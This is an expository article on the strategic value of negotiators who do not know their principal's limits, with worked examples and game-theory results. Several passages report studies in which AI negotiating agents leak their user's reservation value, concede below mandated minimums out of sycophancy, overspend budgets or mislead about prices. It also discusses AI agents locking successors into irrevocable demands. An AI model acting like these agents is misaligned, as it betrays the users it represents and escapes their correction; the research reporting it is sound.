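# Uninformed delegates in bargaining: agents that send a negotiator who does not know their limits

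## What is an uninformed delegate, and why would an agent build one?

An uninformed delegate is a negotiator who bargains for someone else without knowing that person's limit, meaning the worst deal that would leave them no worse off than having no deal. The party that appoints or creates the negotiator is the principal, and the party they bargain with is the counterparty. People have long given their negotiators little discretion, partly because a negotiator who cannot give way is hard to pressure. An AI system that can copy itself or write other agents could go further and build a negotiator that lacks a particular piece of knowledge, such as the principal's limit.

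The usual starting point is a house sale that the economist Thomas Schelling describes in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has little reason to believe him if he just says so. But suppose the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised him to pay at most $16,000 and, under its rules, cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows all this, he can sell for $16,000 or keep the house, and he will sell unless he has already committed himself to a higher price.

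A party's reservation value is the worst price at which a deal is still as good for it as no deal. The buyer's is $20,000; suppose the seller's is a little under $16,000. Any price between the two, known as the bargaining range, leaves both sides better off than walking away, which makes the outcome hard to predict. The buyer would pay $19,000 rather than lose the house if the seller held out for it, and the seller would accept $17,000 rather than keep the house if the buyer held out. Each knows this about the other, so neither can be sure at any price that the other has finished conceding.

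Schelling's solution is commitment, which means voluntarily and irreversibly giving up some freedom of choice. True claims are easier to prove than false ones, so a buyer who wants to be believed about his limit should make it true. He could move his business to another part of town, so that the house really is worth only $16,000 to him, but then he gains nothing by buying it at that price. He could instead make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The agent with the absent board is better placed, because the seller has nobody to approach until the directors meet.

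The agent in effect makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, one that the other side can only accept or reject. A seller who cares only about money accepts any such offer above his reservation value, so whoever makes the offer can take nearly the whole bargaining range.

The seller has to see that the agent cannot depart from his instructions, or the buyer gains nothing by giving up his flexibility. A commitment is credible when the counterparty has good reason to believe that it would hold under pressure, and much of Schelling's chapter concerns ways to arrange that. One way is to set a time limit on the bargaining and send a messenger so far from the principal that the two evidently cannot communicate before time runs out. The messenger need not be stubborn or clever, because nobody can reach him to change his instructions. An American administration negotiating under a statute is in much the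 same position if Congress will plainly not reconvene in time to amend it.

Nothing in these stories requires the negotiator to be ignorant. The board's agent in Schelling's example may know that the house is worth $20,000 to his employers, but he could not act on that knowledge. If a fixed limit and an absent board already secure the low price, it is unclear what keeping the negotiator uninformed would add.

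People ordinarily share private information with the negotiators they send. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that bargain for a user over things like refunds and medical bills, describes the user as handing over authority, private information and a stake in the outcome. Someone who builds an uninformed delegate gives it limited authority and withholds the private information that bears most directly on the price.

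### How knowing less could help

The idea that a negotiator might do better by not knowing something seems to conflict with a well-known result in decision theory. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximises expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by collecting free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

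The reasoning is short. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate it with a bet on a horse that wins or loses $1. To put numbers on it, suppose that the bettor gives the horse an even chance, so that betting and not betting are both worth nothing on average. She can now hear a free tip. She thinks it equally likely to be good or bad, and she would put the horse's chances at 80% after a good tip and 20% after a bad one. After a good tip she bets and expects to gain 60 cents; after a bad one she keeps her dollar. Hearing the tip is therefore worth 30 cents to her. In general, with *p* standing for the things she might learn and *a* for her options,

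Σₚ Pr(p) · maxₐ EU(a | p) ≥ maxₐ Σₚ Pr(p) · EU(a | p).

On the left, she picks the best option for each thing she might learn. On the right, she picks one option for every case, which she could also have picked on the left.

The proof assumes that making an observation does not affect any event on which the success of the available acts depends, a condition Ahmed and Salow stress. Listening to a tip on a horse race meets this condition because it doesn't change how fast the horse runs. Bargaining can easily violate it, because a seller may well behave differently depending on what the buyer's agent has found out. Suppose an agent with full discretion opens a file and learns that his principal would pay up to $20,000. If the seller knows the agent has read it, the seller has grounds to hold out for more, so information that was free to obtain can lead to a worse price for the buyer.

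An agent can lose by looking at information even if the other side doesn't see it look. In a case from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, you must choose between a white box and a black box, and you may first check through the window whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled one of the boxes. If she expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box, and if she expected you not to, she put $2 in the white one. If you don't look and have no idea which she predicted, you take the white box and expect $1. If you look, you become confident that she foresaw it, and you switch to the black box, which you valued at only 50 cents before looking. Schwarz calculates these values using causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about. The rain is irrelevant. You lose because the predictor has already responded to your being the sort of person who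 looks, and a counterparty who could forecast what a principal would tell its delegate might respond in the same way.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls the strategic version of this problem a commitment hazard, the risk that obtaining some information will weaken one's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. His example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold cannot tell how close the cars are, so he cannot reliably swerve at the last moment. If the other driver sees the blindfold and would rather lose than crash, he has to swerve.

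A delegate who does not know the principal's reservation value can still accept any price, but he has no way to judge whether accepting is wise. An anxious delegate might settle that doubt by conceding too much. The analogy to a blindfolded driver is therefore loose, because the blindfold takes away the driver's ability to swerve in time. Ignorance alone does not obviously make a delegate firm, which is a reason to combine it with a limit.

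### The artificial version

An AI agent could build a negotiator that doesn't know its limits, whereas a human principal has to find an ignorant negotiator or withhold information from an existing one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of many AI systems interacting, points out that software agents are quick and easy to duplicate, and that their components can be rewritten and recombined almost arbitrarily.

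Suppose such an agent has something to sell. It sets a floor, the lowest price its delegate may accept, and writes it into the delegate's mandate, the instructions that define which deals the delegate may make. It leaves out its own reservation value, which is lower. Then it cuts off communication with the delegate and lets the counterparty inspect what it has done. The delegate could take any of three forms.

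An uninformed delegate can be a copy of the agent with the reservation value removed. A copy is attractive because it has the same skills and aims, so the agent can expect it to bargain much as the agent would itself. But removing the value is awkward. In the developer documentation for its Claude models, Anthropic describes a "fork", a subagent that copies the conversation so far. If that conversation has disclosed the reservation value, the fork has it too. The agent would have to delete the figure or make the copy before learning it, and even then the copy might be able to work it out from everything else it remembers.

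A purpose-built subagent avoids most of this. Unless it is a fork, a subagent in Anthropic's system starts without the parent's conversation and receives only the text of the parent's prompt. By default, then, it does not know the reservation value, and the parent can restrict its tools to limit what it can look up. But the parent can still communicate with it. Most subagents can be resumed where they left off and asked further questions, and some can exchange messages with other agents in the session. The parent can also start a second subagent with a more generous mandate. Anthropic uses "context isolation" to mean that the subagent's intermediate work stays out of the parent's conversation. Isolation in the bargaining sense is a much stronger condition, under which the principal can no longer inform, overrule or replace the delegate.

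The most drastic form is a successor that takes the agent's place. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, considers AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some contested resource. If the original agent then stops operating, no one is left who could lower the demand. The drawback is that the successor looks after the principal's interests from then on, and if it never learned how bad a failed deal would be, it has no one to ask. This form is close to self-binding, in which an agent irrevocably fixes its own later choices without sending a delegate. The Center also counts changes to an agent's own values as commitments.

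Its other example of a credible commitment is an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that outsiders can audit. Neither example requires the subagent or the successor to be ignorant of anything. As in the house sale, the argument depends only on the demand being visible and impossible to change.

### The parts of the construction

It helps to consider the delegate's limit, ignorance and isolation separately, along with the counterparty's view of all three, because each can be present without the others. For example, Schelling's agent has a limit of $16,000 but may know everything. A delegate told only to get the best price it can has no limit, however little it knows about its principal.

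Keeping a delegate ignorant of the reservation value might have advantages beyond those of limiting its authority. The delegate cannot let the value slip, and nobody can trick or bribe it into revealing it. It also has less reason to resent its instructions. If an agent is told to pay no more than $16,000 for a house but knows that his directors would rather pay $19,000 than lose it, he has a motive to look for a loophole, or to exceed the limit and trust them to ratify the deal later. That motive is much weaker if he has only ever seen the $16,000 figure. These are plausible reasons to build an uninformed delegate, but both assume that the limit might not hold. If the delegate cannot exceed its mandate, a loophole is no use to it, and a leak reveals only what the principal would have accepted in other circumstances.

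The delegate's ignorance is also separate from the counterparty's. Schelling says explicitly that his tactic can work when each side knows everything about the other, including the buyer's true valuation. A seller may know that the house is worth $20,000 to the board and still face an agent who cannot pay that much. Hiding the value from the seller is ordinary secrecy, which doesn't require the principal to hide it from its own negotiator.

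The benefit of isolation is easiest to see in a setup that lacks it, such as *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*. There, the mandate has two thresholds, which separate the deals the agent may accept on its own from those on which it must consult the user, and in 30% of the situations the user tightens the mandate partway through. This arrangement suits a user who wants to stay in control, but a counterparty who knows that the agent can consult someone has good reason to keep pushing, since a refusal may only mean that the agent has not yet asked.

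Some parts of the arrangement are probably easier to show to the counterparty than others. The mandate is a document, so the counterparty can read it. It is harder to show that no message from the principal could reach the delegate, although distance and a deadline were enough in the messenger's case. Showing that the delegate does not know a certain number seems harder still, because the counterparty would have to confirm that the number is nowhere in the delegate's memory and that the delegate could not reconstruct it.

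### Ignorance of threats

An older and more familiar kind of strategic ignorance is not knowing what the other side is demanding or threatening. In Bostrom's account, blackmail cannot take place until the target believes that the blackmailer holds something damaging. Schelling likewise observes that a person may escape a threat by being unreachable or by seeming unable to understand it. He suggests that genuine ignorance may work best, since it is more convincing than pretence. Genuine ignorance is still risky, because if the other party is not convinced and commits himself to the threat anyway, both sides lose.

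This protection against threats works by blocking messages from the counterparty. An uninformed delegate has to receive such messages, because it is there to hear offers and answer them. It lacks a fact about its own side, so an agent builds one by closing the line from the principal to the delegate and leaving the counterparty's line open.

They overlap in one case. A principal who can no longer reach its delegate may also have stopped hearing from the counterparty, so a threat meant to make the principal relent never arrives. Even if it does arrive, a fully isolated principal cannot give in through the delegate. In the house sale, the seller could write to the directors threatening to sell to somebody else, but the directors cannot meet to raise the offer.

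## Does the delegate's limit or its ignorance move the price?

A small numerical example can separate the two effects. A seller has an item worth 100 to the only buyer. The seller's reservation value is either 20 or 50, with equal odds, and both sides know the odds. The buyer makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone cares only about money, and a negotiator who is indifferent accepts (without this assumption, the buyer could offer a penny more). A sale creates a gain of 80 when the reservation value is 20 and 50 when it is 50, for an average of 65. The parties are bargaining over how to divide this gain.

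The versions below differ in what the seller's negotiator knows, what the buyer can see, and which offers the negotiator may accept. An informed negotiator can be the seller itself or a delegate that knows everything the seller knows, and the arithmetic is the same in either case.

### Six versions of one sale

Suppose first that the seller knows its value, keeps it hidden and is free to accept any offer. An offer of 20 succeeds only half the time, so the buyer expects to gain ½ × (100 − 20) = 40 from it. An offer of 50 always succeeds and gives the buyer 100 − 50 = 50. Offers between 20 and 50 cost more than 20 but succeed no more often. The buyer therefore offers 50, and the seller gains 30 when its value is 20 and nothing when its value is 50, an average of 15. This average gain is an information rent, which a party earns because the other side does not know its reservation value.

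The rent disappears if the seller is a transparent agent, one whose decision procedure the counterparty can read and check. The buyer reads the value, offers exactly 20 or exactly 50, and keeps the whole 65. Liu (2026) scripted a counterparty that behaves like this buyer in *Faithful Delegates?*, the paper that introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench. Once an agent discloses its reservation value, the counterparty offers that amount and holds there. A careful rule-based agent earned an average of 0.70 against this counterparty, on a scale where 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could reach. When Liu added one sentence stating the agent's limit, the average fell to 0.00. The script guarantees that drop, so the result illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

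Real language models have not fully exploited knowing the other side's limit. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of models haggle over cheap household goods for up to six rounds. When only the buyer knew both reservation prices, the seller still took between 62% and 68% of the available gains, depending on the model, because the informed buyers drifted towards the sellers' high demands. The sellers knew their own reservation price and lacked only the buyer's, so the result doesn't support hiding a seller's value from its own delegate. It does suggest that a seller whose limit is known to a buyer of this kind may still get some of the gains. But both sides could make offers in that game, and further training for profit made the models stronger bargainers, so a seller can't count on buyers staying this weak.

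If the seller instead sends a delegate that knows the odds but not the true value, and has no floor, the delegate estimates that the good is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 50 = 35 to the seller and accepts 35. The buyer therefore offers 35. The seller gains 15 when the true value is 20 and loses 15 when it is 50, which averages zero. A seller with a hidden value would have refused 35 when the value was 50, and the buyer paid 50 to avoid that risk. The ignorant delegate never refuses 35, so the information rent passes to the buyer. A seller whose value the buyer could already read loses nothing on average by sending such a delegate, but it takes on a gamble.

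If the same delegate has an irrevocable floor of 90 and the buyer can see it, every offer below 90 fails. The buyer would rather gain 10 than nothing, so it offers 90. The seller gains 70 or 40, an average of 55. The buyer still makes the only offer, but the seller moved earlier by fixing the floor.

A delegate that knows the value gets the same outcome if it has the same floor. Like the board's agent in Schelling's house sale, it cannot act on what it knows, so the buyer has to pay 90 even if the true value is public.

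In the last version the delegate is uninformed and has instructions to hold out for 90, but it may depart from them when doing so would serve the seller. Suppose the buyer offers 40. No second offer is coming, so a refusal brings the seller nothing, while accepting brings 40 for something worth 35 on average. The delegate accepts. The same reasoning applies to 39, 38 and so on down to 35, which is what a buyer who foresees it will offer. (A delegate that took 90 for the seller's true value would hold out, but this one knows the odds.)

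| Seller's negotiator | Buyer's offer | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, value hidden, no floor | 50 | 15 | 50 |
| Informed, value readable, no floor | 20 or 50 | 0 | 65 |
| Uninformed, no floor | 35 | 0 | 65 |
| Uninformed, irrevocable floor of 90 | 90 | 55 | 10 |
| Informed, irrevocable floor of 90 | 90 | 55 | 10 |
| Uninformed, told 90 but free to depart from it | 35 | 0 | 65 |

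The whole gain comes from the binding floor. With the floor in place, taking away the delegate's knowledge changes nothing. Without the floor, the delegate's ignorance costs the seller 15 if the seller's value was hidden and does not help if that value was readable.

This does not depend much on the number 90. Any irrevocable floor *f* from 50, the seller's highest possible value, up to 100 gives the seller an average of *f* − 35, whether or not the delegate is informed. Below 50 the delegate's knowledge matters, and ignorance can hurt the seller. Suppose the floor is 40. An uninformed delegate accepts 40 every time, and the seller averages 5. If the buyer doesn't know the seller's value, an informed delegate turns down 40 when that value is 50. Offering 40 then earns the buyer an average of ½ × 60 = 30, while offering 50 earns a certain 50, so the buyer offers 50 and the seller averages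 15.

The odds that the seller's value is low matter more. If the buyer thinks the low value is more than 62.5% likely, it prefers to offer 20 to a seller with a hidden value and risk losing the sale. That seller then gains nothing, and no sale takes place when its value is 50. An uninformed delegate without a floor would complete those sales, but the buyer would offer it the average value and keep all the expected gain. Ignorance without a floor can help the seller in other kinds of bargaining, but not in this one.

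The floor could also prevent a sale that could have benefited both sides. If the good turned out to be worth only 80 to the buyer, a delegate with a floor of 90 could not sell it, whether informed or not.

### What ignorance does for human negotiators

The example assumes that delegates never accidentally reveal a number, judge offers without bias and cannot exceed a binding mandate. People are less reliable, so a human principal may have good reasons to keep a negotiator uninformed, even though the arithmetic shows no benefit from doing so. Those reasons apply only partly to a programmable agent.

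The simplest use for a delegate's ignorance is protection against leaks. In the example, a leak cuts the average gain of a seller with a hidden value and no floor from 15 to zero. Withholding the value from the delegate prevents the leak but, on its own, costs the seller the same 15. Adding an irrevocable floor of 50 recovers that average gain, because the buyer then offers 50 and the delegate has nothing to give away. The benefit is real but modest, since a seller able to bind its delegate to 50 could presumably bind it to 90 and not worry about leaks.

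A conventional program does not need this protection. Liu's careful rule-based agent had access to the reservation value throughout but never disclosed it, and in 92% of scenarios it reached the right outcome without breaching its duties of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The 17 open-weight language models that Liu tested were much less reliable, disclosing the value in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model. Liu tried remedies on one model, but neither prompting nor a guard written in code raised its rate of faithful success much.

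Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tried to make models more discreet by writing a prompt of seven loyalty rules and by training smaller models to imitate a larger one that had such a prompt. With both methods, models that leaked less also refused more of their principal's own legitimate requests. Withholding the principal's limit from the delegate avoids this trade-off, at least for the limit itself, because the delegate can talk freely without any risk of revealing it. Ignorance is therefore a sensible precaution for a delegate built on a language model wherever the limit needs to stay secret.

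A negotiator's offers can also reveal its limit, even if it says nothing revealing. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, simulated 3,000 negotiations by an agent whose offers rose along a smooth curve towards its private budget. Three standard machine-learning models, trained on past negotiations, inferred the budget to within 5% of its range about 82% to 83% of the time. When Rani added random noise to the offers, mostly in the early rounds, the models' accuracy fell to between 32.5% and 40.2%, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97% to about 90%. These figures probably overstate the protection, since the models had trained on offers without noise. The agent also never offered more than its true budget, and Rani acknowledges that a careful observer might learn something from that.

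The offers revealed the budget because the agent calculated them from it. A program can follow a concession schedule that does not use the reservation value, even if the value is stored elsewhere in its memory. Withholding the number from human delegates is useful because people find it hard to disregard a number they know, but software can disregard it completely if its designer controls which parts of the program use it.

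Separately, a delegate who knows that 60 is an excellent price may be tempted to accept it just to get the deal done. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found something similar in AI buyers. They set budgets from a fifth below the wholesale price to a fifth above the retail price, and told every buyer to get the lowest price it could. Buyers with larger budgets won smaller discounts because they tended to accept a price as soon as it came within budget. Discounts at the two budget extremes differed by nearly nine percentage points. Some buyers revealed their budgets when the seller asked, then paid more than the retail price.

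The experiment does not separate the effect of the delegate's ignorance from the effect of its limit, because the budget was the buyer's only limit. A user who states a budget below what they would really pay both gives the agent a tighter limit and hides the extra money. The tighter limit may explain most of the effect, so the result may not be a reason to keep a delegate from knowing how much its principal could afford.

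Some of the buyer models also exceeded tight budgets, even though no one had told them that the user could pay more. All of them stayed within budgets at or above the retail price. The overall rate of overspending ran from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, both now old models. Li and Shi attribute this kind of concession to sycophancy, the tendency of trained models to defer to whoever is speaking to them. In their example, a buyer threatens to walk away from a used car unless the seller takes $11,500, and the seller's agent agrees although its principal's minimum is $12,000. Hiding a still lower figure from the agent would not prevent a concession made for this reason. A separate check that blocks any acceptance below the minimum would prevent it, and would work just as well if the agent knew about the lower figure.

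A third argument for ignorance is that it might reduce self-serving bias. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments in which people's judgments of fairness favour their own side and negotiations fail as a result. In some of these, students took the role of one party to a legal dispute and, after half an hour's preparation, tended to overrate that party's case. Babcock and Loewenstein trace the bias to selective evaluation of information, so a delegate with less information might have less to distort.

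Keeping the delegate uninformed may not remove the bias, because the delegate still knows which side it is on, and the students' bias came from their role. Asking participants to write down the weaknesses of their own case before they began did remove the bias, along with the failed negotiations. That exercise makes people think harder about the facts. The bias also makes negotiators too stubborn, while temptation makes them too soft, so a principal that mainly worries its delegate will give way might not want to remove the bias.

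It is unclear how far language models share this bias. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), models divided resources among a group of people while playing the role of one of them. Some answers favoured that person and others sacrificed that person's share. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) raises the concern that a model in an attorney's role will include or omit relevant facts to suit its side. Such a delegate might misjudge a value that depends on disputed facts, such as the likely outcome of a lawsuit. A programmable agent could get its estimate from a separate process that is not told which side the estimate is for. The example requires no estimate because the value is simply 20 or 50.

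In the example, not knowing which of the two values is correct does not make the delegate's refusal sincere. Schelling remarks that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. A delegate who knows that the good is worth 20 to the seller has to put on an act when turning down 60 as too low. The uninformed delegate would be acting too, because it knows that the value is at most 50 and that 60 is therefore a good price.

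Honesty is a better reason to keep a delegate uninformed. In the experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, another model rated how truthful the better-informed bargainers were about their own reservation prices, on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness. When only one side knew both prices, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the level defined as misleading but technically true. Training for profit made the models less honest. A delegate that does not know the value cannot knowingly misstate it, although it could still invent one. But a delegate with a binding floor has no need to discuss the value, because it can truthfully say, whether informed or not, that it may not sell for less than 90.

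Human negotiators can also have their own reasons to be firm. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it represents, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. This holds even if the company knows every detail of the case. With a software delegate, a buyer who can read the rule that rejects offers below 90, and can see that nobody can change it, does not need to judge whether the delegate will really reject a lower offer.

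## When is not knowing an advantage in its own right?

In the sale where the seller's value was 20 or 50, a delegate's ignorance gained the seller nothing, but it can help in other kinds of bargaining. Schelling remarks that genuine ignorance can help a player if the opponent recognises it and takes it into account. He adds that it never helps in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss and a player wants to keep its plans hidden. In bargaining, both sides lose if there is no deal, so a player can gain by letting the other side see how it will behave and adjust to it.

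The other side must know that the delegate is uninformed because, given Good's theorem, ignorance can help only by changing what the other side does. A buyer who wrongly thinks the delegate is fully informed will make the same offer as they would to an informed delegate, and the uninformed delegate will be less able to judge it.

Economists have worked out several cases in which recognised ignorance pays even though nobody has fixed a floor or a ceiling on the price.

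### Learning just enough

Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, study a buyer who chooses how much to find out about an object before the seller names a take-it-or-leave-it price. The object is worth nothing to the seller. In their main example, its value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The seller knows what kind of information the buyer is getting but not what it has told her, and she buys if her best estimate of the value is at least the price. (Here the seller makes the offer, so the buyer is the one who might benefit from ignorance.)

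If the buyer knows the value exactly, a seller who charges *p* makes a sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. He does best by charging ½, which earns him ¼ on average. The buyer then buys half the time, when the object is worth ¾ to her on average, so her average gain is ½ × (¾ − ½) = ⅛. The possible gains from trade average ½, and the remaining ⅛ is lost because the object goes unsold whenever it is worth less than ½.

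The buyer does worse if she knows nothing. Her estimate is then always ½, so the seller charges ½ and she gains nothing on average, like a seller's uninformed delegate who has no floor.

The buyer does better with a little information. Suppose she learns only whether the value is above 0.618. If it is, her estimate is 0.809, the middle of the upper range, and if not, it is 0.309. The seller therefore considers only these two prices. At 0.309 he always sells, and at 0.809 he sells 38.2% of the time, so either price earns him 0.309 on average. He would strictly prefer the lower price if the cut-off were slightly higher. If he picks the lower price, the buyer's average gain is 0.5 − 0.309 = 0.191, about 50% more than she gets when she knows the exact value.

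The price falls because a buyer with coarse information has the same estimate for many different values. An informed buyer might value the object at 0.1 or at 0.6, and a seller who charges ½ gives up the first sale to earn more on the second. A buyer who knows only that the value is below 0.618 estimates it at 0.309 in both cases. If the seller charges even slightly more than 0.309, he loses all of those sales, which make up 62% of his total.

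Roesler and Szentes find the information that serves the buyer best. It spreads her estimates so that, between the lowest estimate *q* and the highest *B*, lost sales exactly offset any price increase. Her estimate is at least *s* with probability *q*/*s* for every *s* in that range, so a price of *s* earns *s* × *q*/*s* = *q*. Since the seller gains nothing by charging more than *q*, he charges *q* and always sells. In the example, *q* is about 0.204 and *B* is about 0.87.

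| What the buyer learns | Price | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Whether the value is above 0.618 | 0.309 | 0.191 | 0.309 |
| The best information for her | 0.204 | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| The exact value | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

She cannot push the price much lower. If no price earns the seller more than *q*, her estimate reaches *s* with probability at most *q*/*s*, and adding this up over all values of *s* shows that her average estimate is at most *q*(1 − ln *q*). Her average estimate must equal the average value, ½, so *q* cannot be below about 0.187. The true minimum is a little higher because her estimates must also come from some real information about the value.

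Compared with knowing everything, the best information raises the buyer's average gain by about 0.17. Most of this, 0.125, comes from sales that would otherwise have fallen through, and the seller loses only about 0.05. The buyer purchases every time, so what she learns never changes her decision and helps her only through its effect on the price. About a fifth of the time, she pays more than the object is worth to her.

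A principal could use this to set up a partly informed delegate. Someone who has read the full appraisal would tell the delegate only whether the value is "high" or "low", with the cut-off at 0.618, and instruct it to buy whenever the object is probably worth the price. The delegate doesn't need a price ceiling or a stubborn temperament. If it has heard "low" and the seller asks for 0.5, it refuses because it expects the object to be worth less than that. By contrast, the uninformed delegate that was told to hold out for 90 had good reason to give in.

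The principal still has to commit to keeping the delegate ignorant. Once the seller has named a low price, the principal would like the delegate to check that the object is worth that much. A seller who expects this check is facing a fully informed buyer and will charge ½. Isolating the delegate therefore still matters, but now because it prevents the principal from passing on more information, rather than from raising a limit.

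If the principal can impose an irrevocable ceiling, it should do that instead of giving its delegate coarse information. A seller who sees that the delegate can pay no more than 0.05 will sell for 0.05, and the buyer's average gain is 0.45. Coarse information suits a principal that can prove what its delegate doesn't know but can't bind the delegate to a price.

The result also depends on the odds. In the 20-or-50 sale, the buyer was already offering 50, which every seller accepts, so giving the seller coarser information could not have raised the offer. Roesler and Szentes also find that, if the object is worth something to the seller, the information that is best for the buyer can lead her to buy it even when it is worth more to him, which wastes some of the gains from trade.

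### When the other side can't see what you have learned

Roesler and Szentes assume that the seller knows exactly how the buyer's information relates to the true value. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes 2021) drops this assumption and lets the buyer gather information in private. The low price then no longer holds. If the seller charged 0.204, believing that the buyer had limited herself to the information that was best for her, the buyer would do better by secretly finding out whether the object was worth that much. The seller can foresee this, so the price has to be one at which the buyer would not want to have learned more.

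With free information and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, several outcomes pass that test. In the best one for both sides, the buyer learns the exact value and pays ½. In the worst, her estimates follow the same pattern that served her best when the seller could observe it, but the price is about 0.715. At that price, her information already tells her whether to buy the object, so she has no use for more. The seller earns about 0.2 on average from this pattern whether or not he can observe it, but the buyer's average gain can fall from 0.3 when he observes it to about 0.04 when he can't.

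Ravid and colleagues then suppose that learning has a cost. As that cost approaches zero, the outcome approaches the worst one. They conclude that a buyer may be much better off already having information than being able to get it cheaply, and suggest this could help explain why experienced traders get better prices than newcomers who could easily look up the same facts. A delegate who can easily read the appraisal, without the seller being able to observe whether they have, is in roughly the newcomer's position.

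Ignorance can be an advantage even when the other party doesn't know whether someone is ignorant. Kessler (1998), in *The Value of Ignorance*, considers someone who can privately gather information before another party offers a contract, such as a contractor who may learn about a job's costs before the client proposes terms. When there are only two possible states of affairs, the contractor benefits from having some chance of learning nothing, so no equilibrium has a perfectly informed contractor, even if a little more information would cost nothing. As Roesler and Szentes describe the model, the client's terms depend on the probability that the contractor is informed. The client has to know that probability but not whether the contractor has actually learned anything.

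A principal could imitate this by using a lottery to decide whether to brief its delegate. The counterparty would have to trust the lottery's odds, but would not have to search the delegate's memory.

The ignorant party can also publicly refuse information. Taneva and Wiseman (2021), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, give the example of two companies bidding to supply a government agency with internet access. The agency needs one of two equally likely technical solutions and issues a report that reveals which. The small company can invest in one solution in advance, which lets it bid low, or invest in neither and bid high. The large company never invests and only chooses whether to bid high or low.

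If both companies read the report, the small one invests in the right solution, the large one responds with a low bid, and each earns 1. Suppose instead that the small company visibly declines to read it. Against a high bid, it would earn 1.5 on average by investing blindly and 2 by not investing. Against a low bid, it would earn −0.5 on average by investing blindly and 0 by not investing. It therefore does not invest. The large company expects this and bids high, so each company earns 2. The agency loses because it gets neither low bids nor a solution built for it.

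The small company has a strong incentive to read the report in secret. If it did so while the large company bid high, it would invest in the right solution and earn 3. Taneva and Wiseman therefore assume that everyone sees whether a player has looked and that a player who declines cannot look later. Without these assumptions, looking would never be worse than not looking, and the large company would have no reason to believe that the small one had not looked.

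They suggest that the small company could prove its ignorance by submitting its bid before the report comes out, or immediately afterwards. Similarly, a principal could send its delegate off before an appraisal comes back. The counterparty could check when the delegate was sent and that the principal had no way to contact it afterwards. This only works for facts the principal has yet to learn. If the principal already knows its reservation value, the timing proves nothing unless the delegate was built from materials that never contained that value.

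Being able to refuse information does not always help. Taneva and Wiseman also study what happens when the supplier of the information expects some players to refuse it and redesigns it accordingly. In some cases, every player is worse off than if none of them could refuse.

### A delegate nobody can predict

A principal can also create useful uncertainty by sending a delegate whose rule for accepting offers is unknown even to the principal. Konrad and Thum (2020), in *Equilibrium opacity in ultimatum‐offer bargaining*, call such delegates opaque. An opaque delegate may know everything about its principal's position.

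Suppose a good is worth 40 to the seller and 100 to the buyer, and both know this. The buyer makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. (In Konrad and Thum's model the seller makes the offer and the buyer gains from opacity, but the arithmetic is the same with the roles swapped.) If the seller bargains for itself, the buyer offers 40 and the seller gains nothing. Suppose instead that the seller sends a delegate whose lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be 40 − *d* or 40 + *d*, and only the delegate knows which.

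The buyer can make a safe offer of 40 + *d*, which the delegate is sure to accept, and gain 60 − *d*. Or it can gamble on 40 − *d*, which succeeds half the time and gives an average gain of ½ × (60 + *d*) = 30 + *d*/2. The safe offer is at least as good when

60 − *d* ≥ 30 + *d*/2, that is, when *d* ≤ 20.

The seller's best choice is therefore *d* = 20, assuming that an indifferent buyer makes the offer that is sure to be accepted. The delegate's minimum is then either 20 or 60, so the buyer offers 60, the sale always goes through, and the seller gains 20 instead of nothing. The delegate is less predictable but no tougher on average, since the minimum still averages 40.

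The seller loses heavily if it sets *d* too high. At *d* = 22 the buyer prefers to gamble and offers 18. Half the time the delegate refuses, and half the time it sells something worth 40 for 18, so the seller loses 11 on average. The seller can also lose by overestimating what the good is worth to the buyer. If that value is really 94, the buyer plays safe only up to *d* = 18, and a seller who has chosen 20 loses 10 on average. A cautious seller would therefore keep *d* well below the limit.

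The buyer's uncertainty produces the whole gain, whether or not the delegate knows that the good is worth 40 to the seller. The seller's own ignorance matters indirectly, because if the seller could see the delegate's minimum and replace a soft delegate, the buyer would stop believing in the even odds.

Lamprecht and Thum (2022), in *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision*, describe where this unpredictability might come from. A politician who signs an agreement may personally lose votes or be denied promotion, or may get private satisfaction from supporting a cause. Negotiators with long public records are fairly predictable, so a principal who wants opacity might send a newcomer, or design a decision procedure for a group of delegates. A delegate whose own minimum is 60 doesn't need instructions to be firm, because it would rather go home without a deal than take 55. But the seller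 must be unable to overrule the delegate, since the seller itself would take 55.

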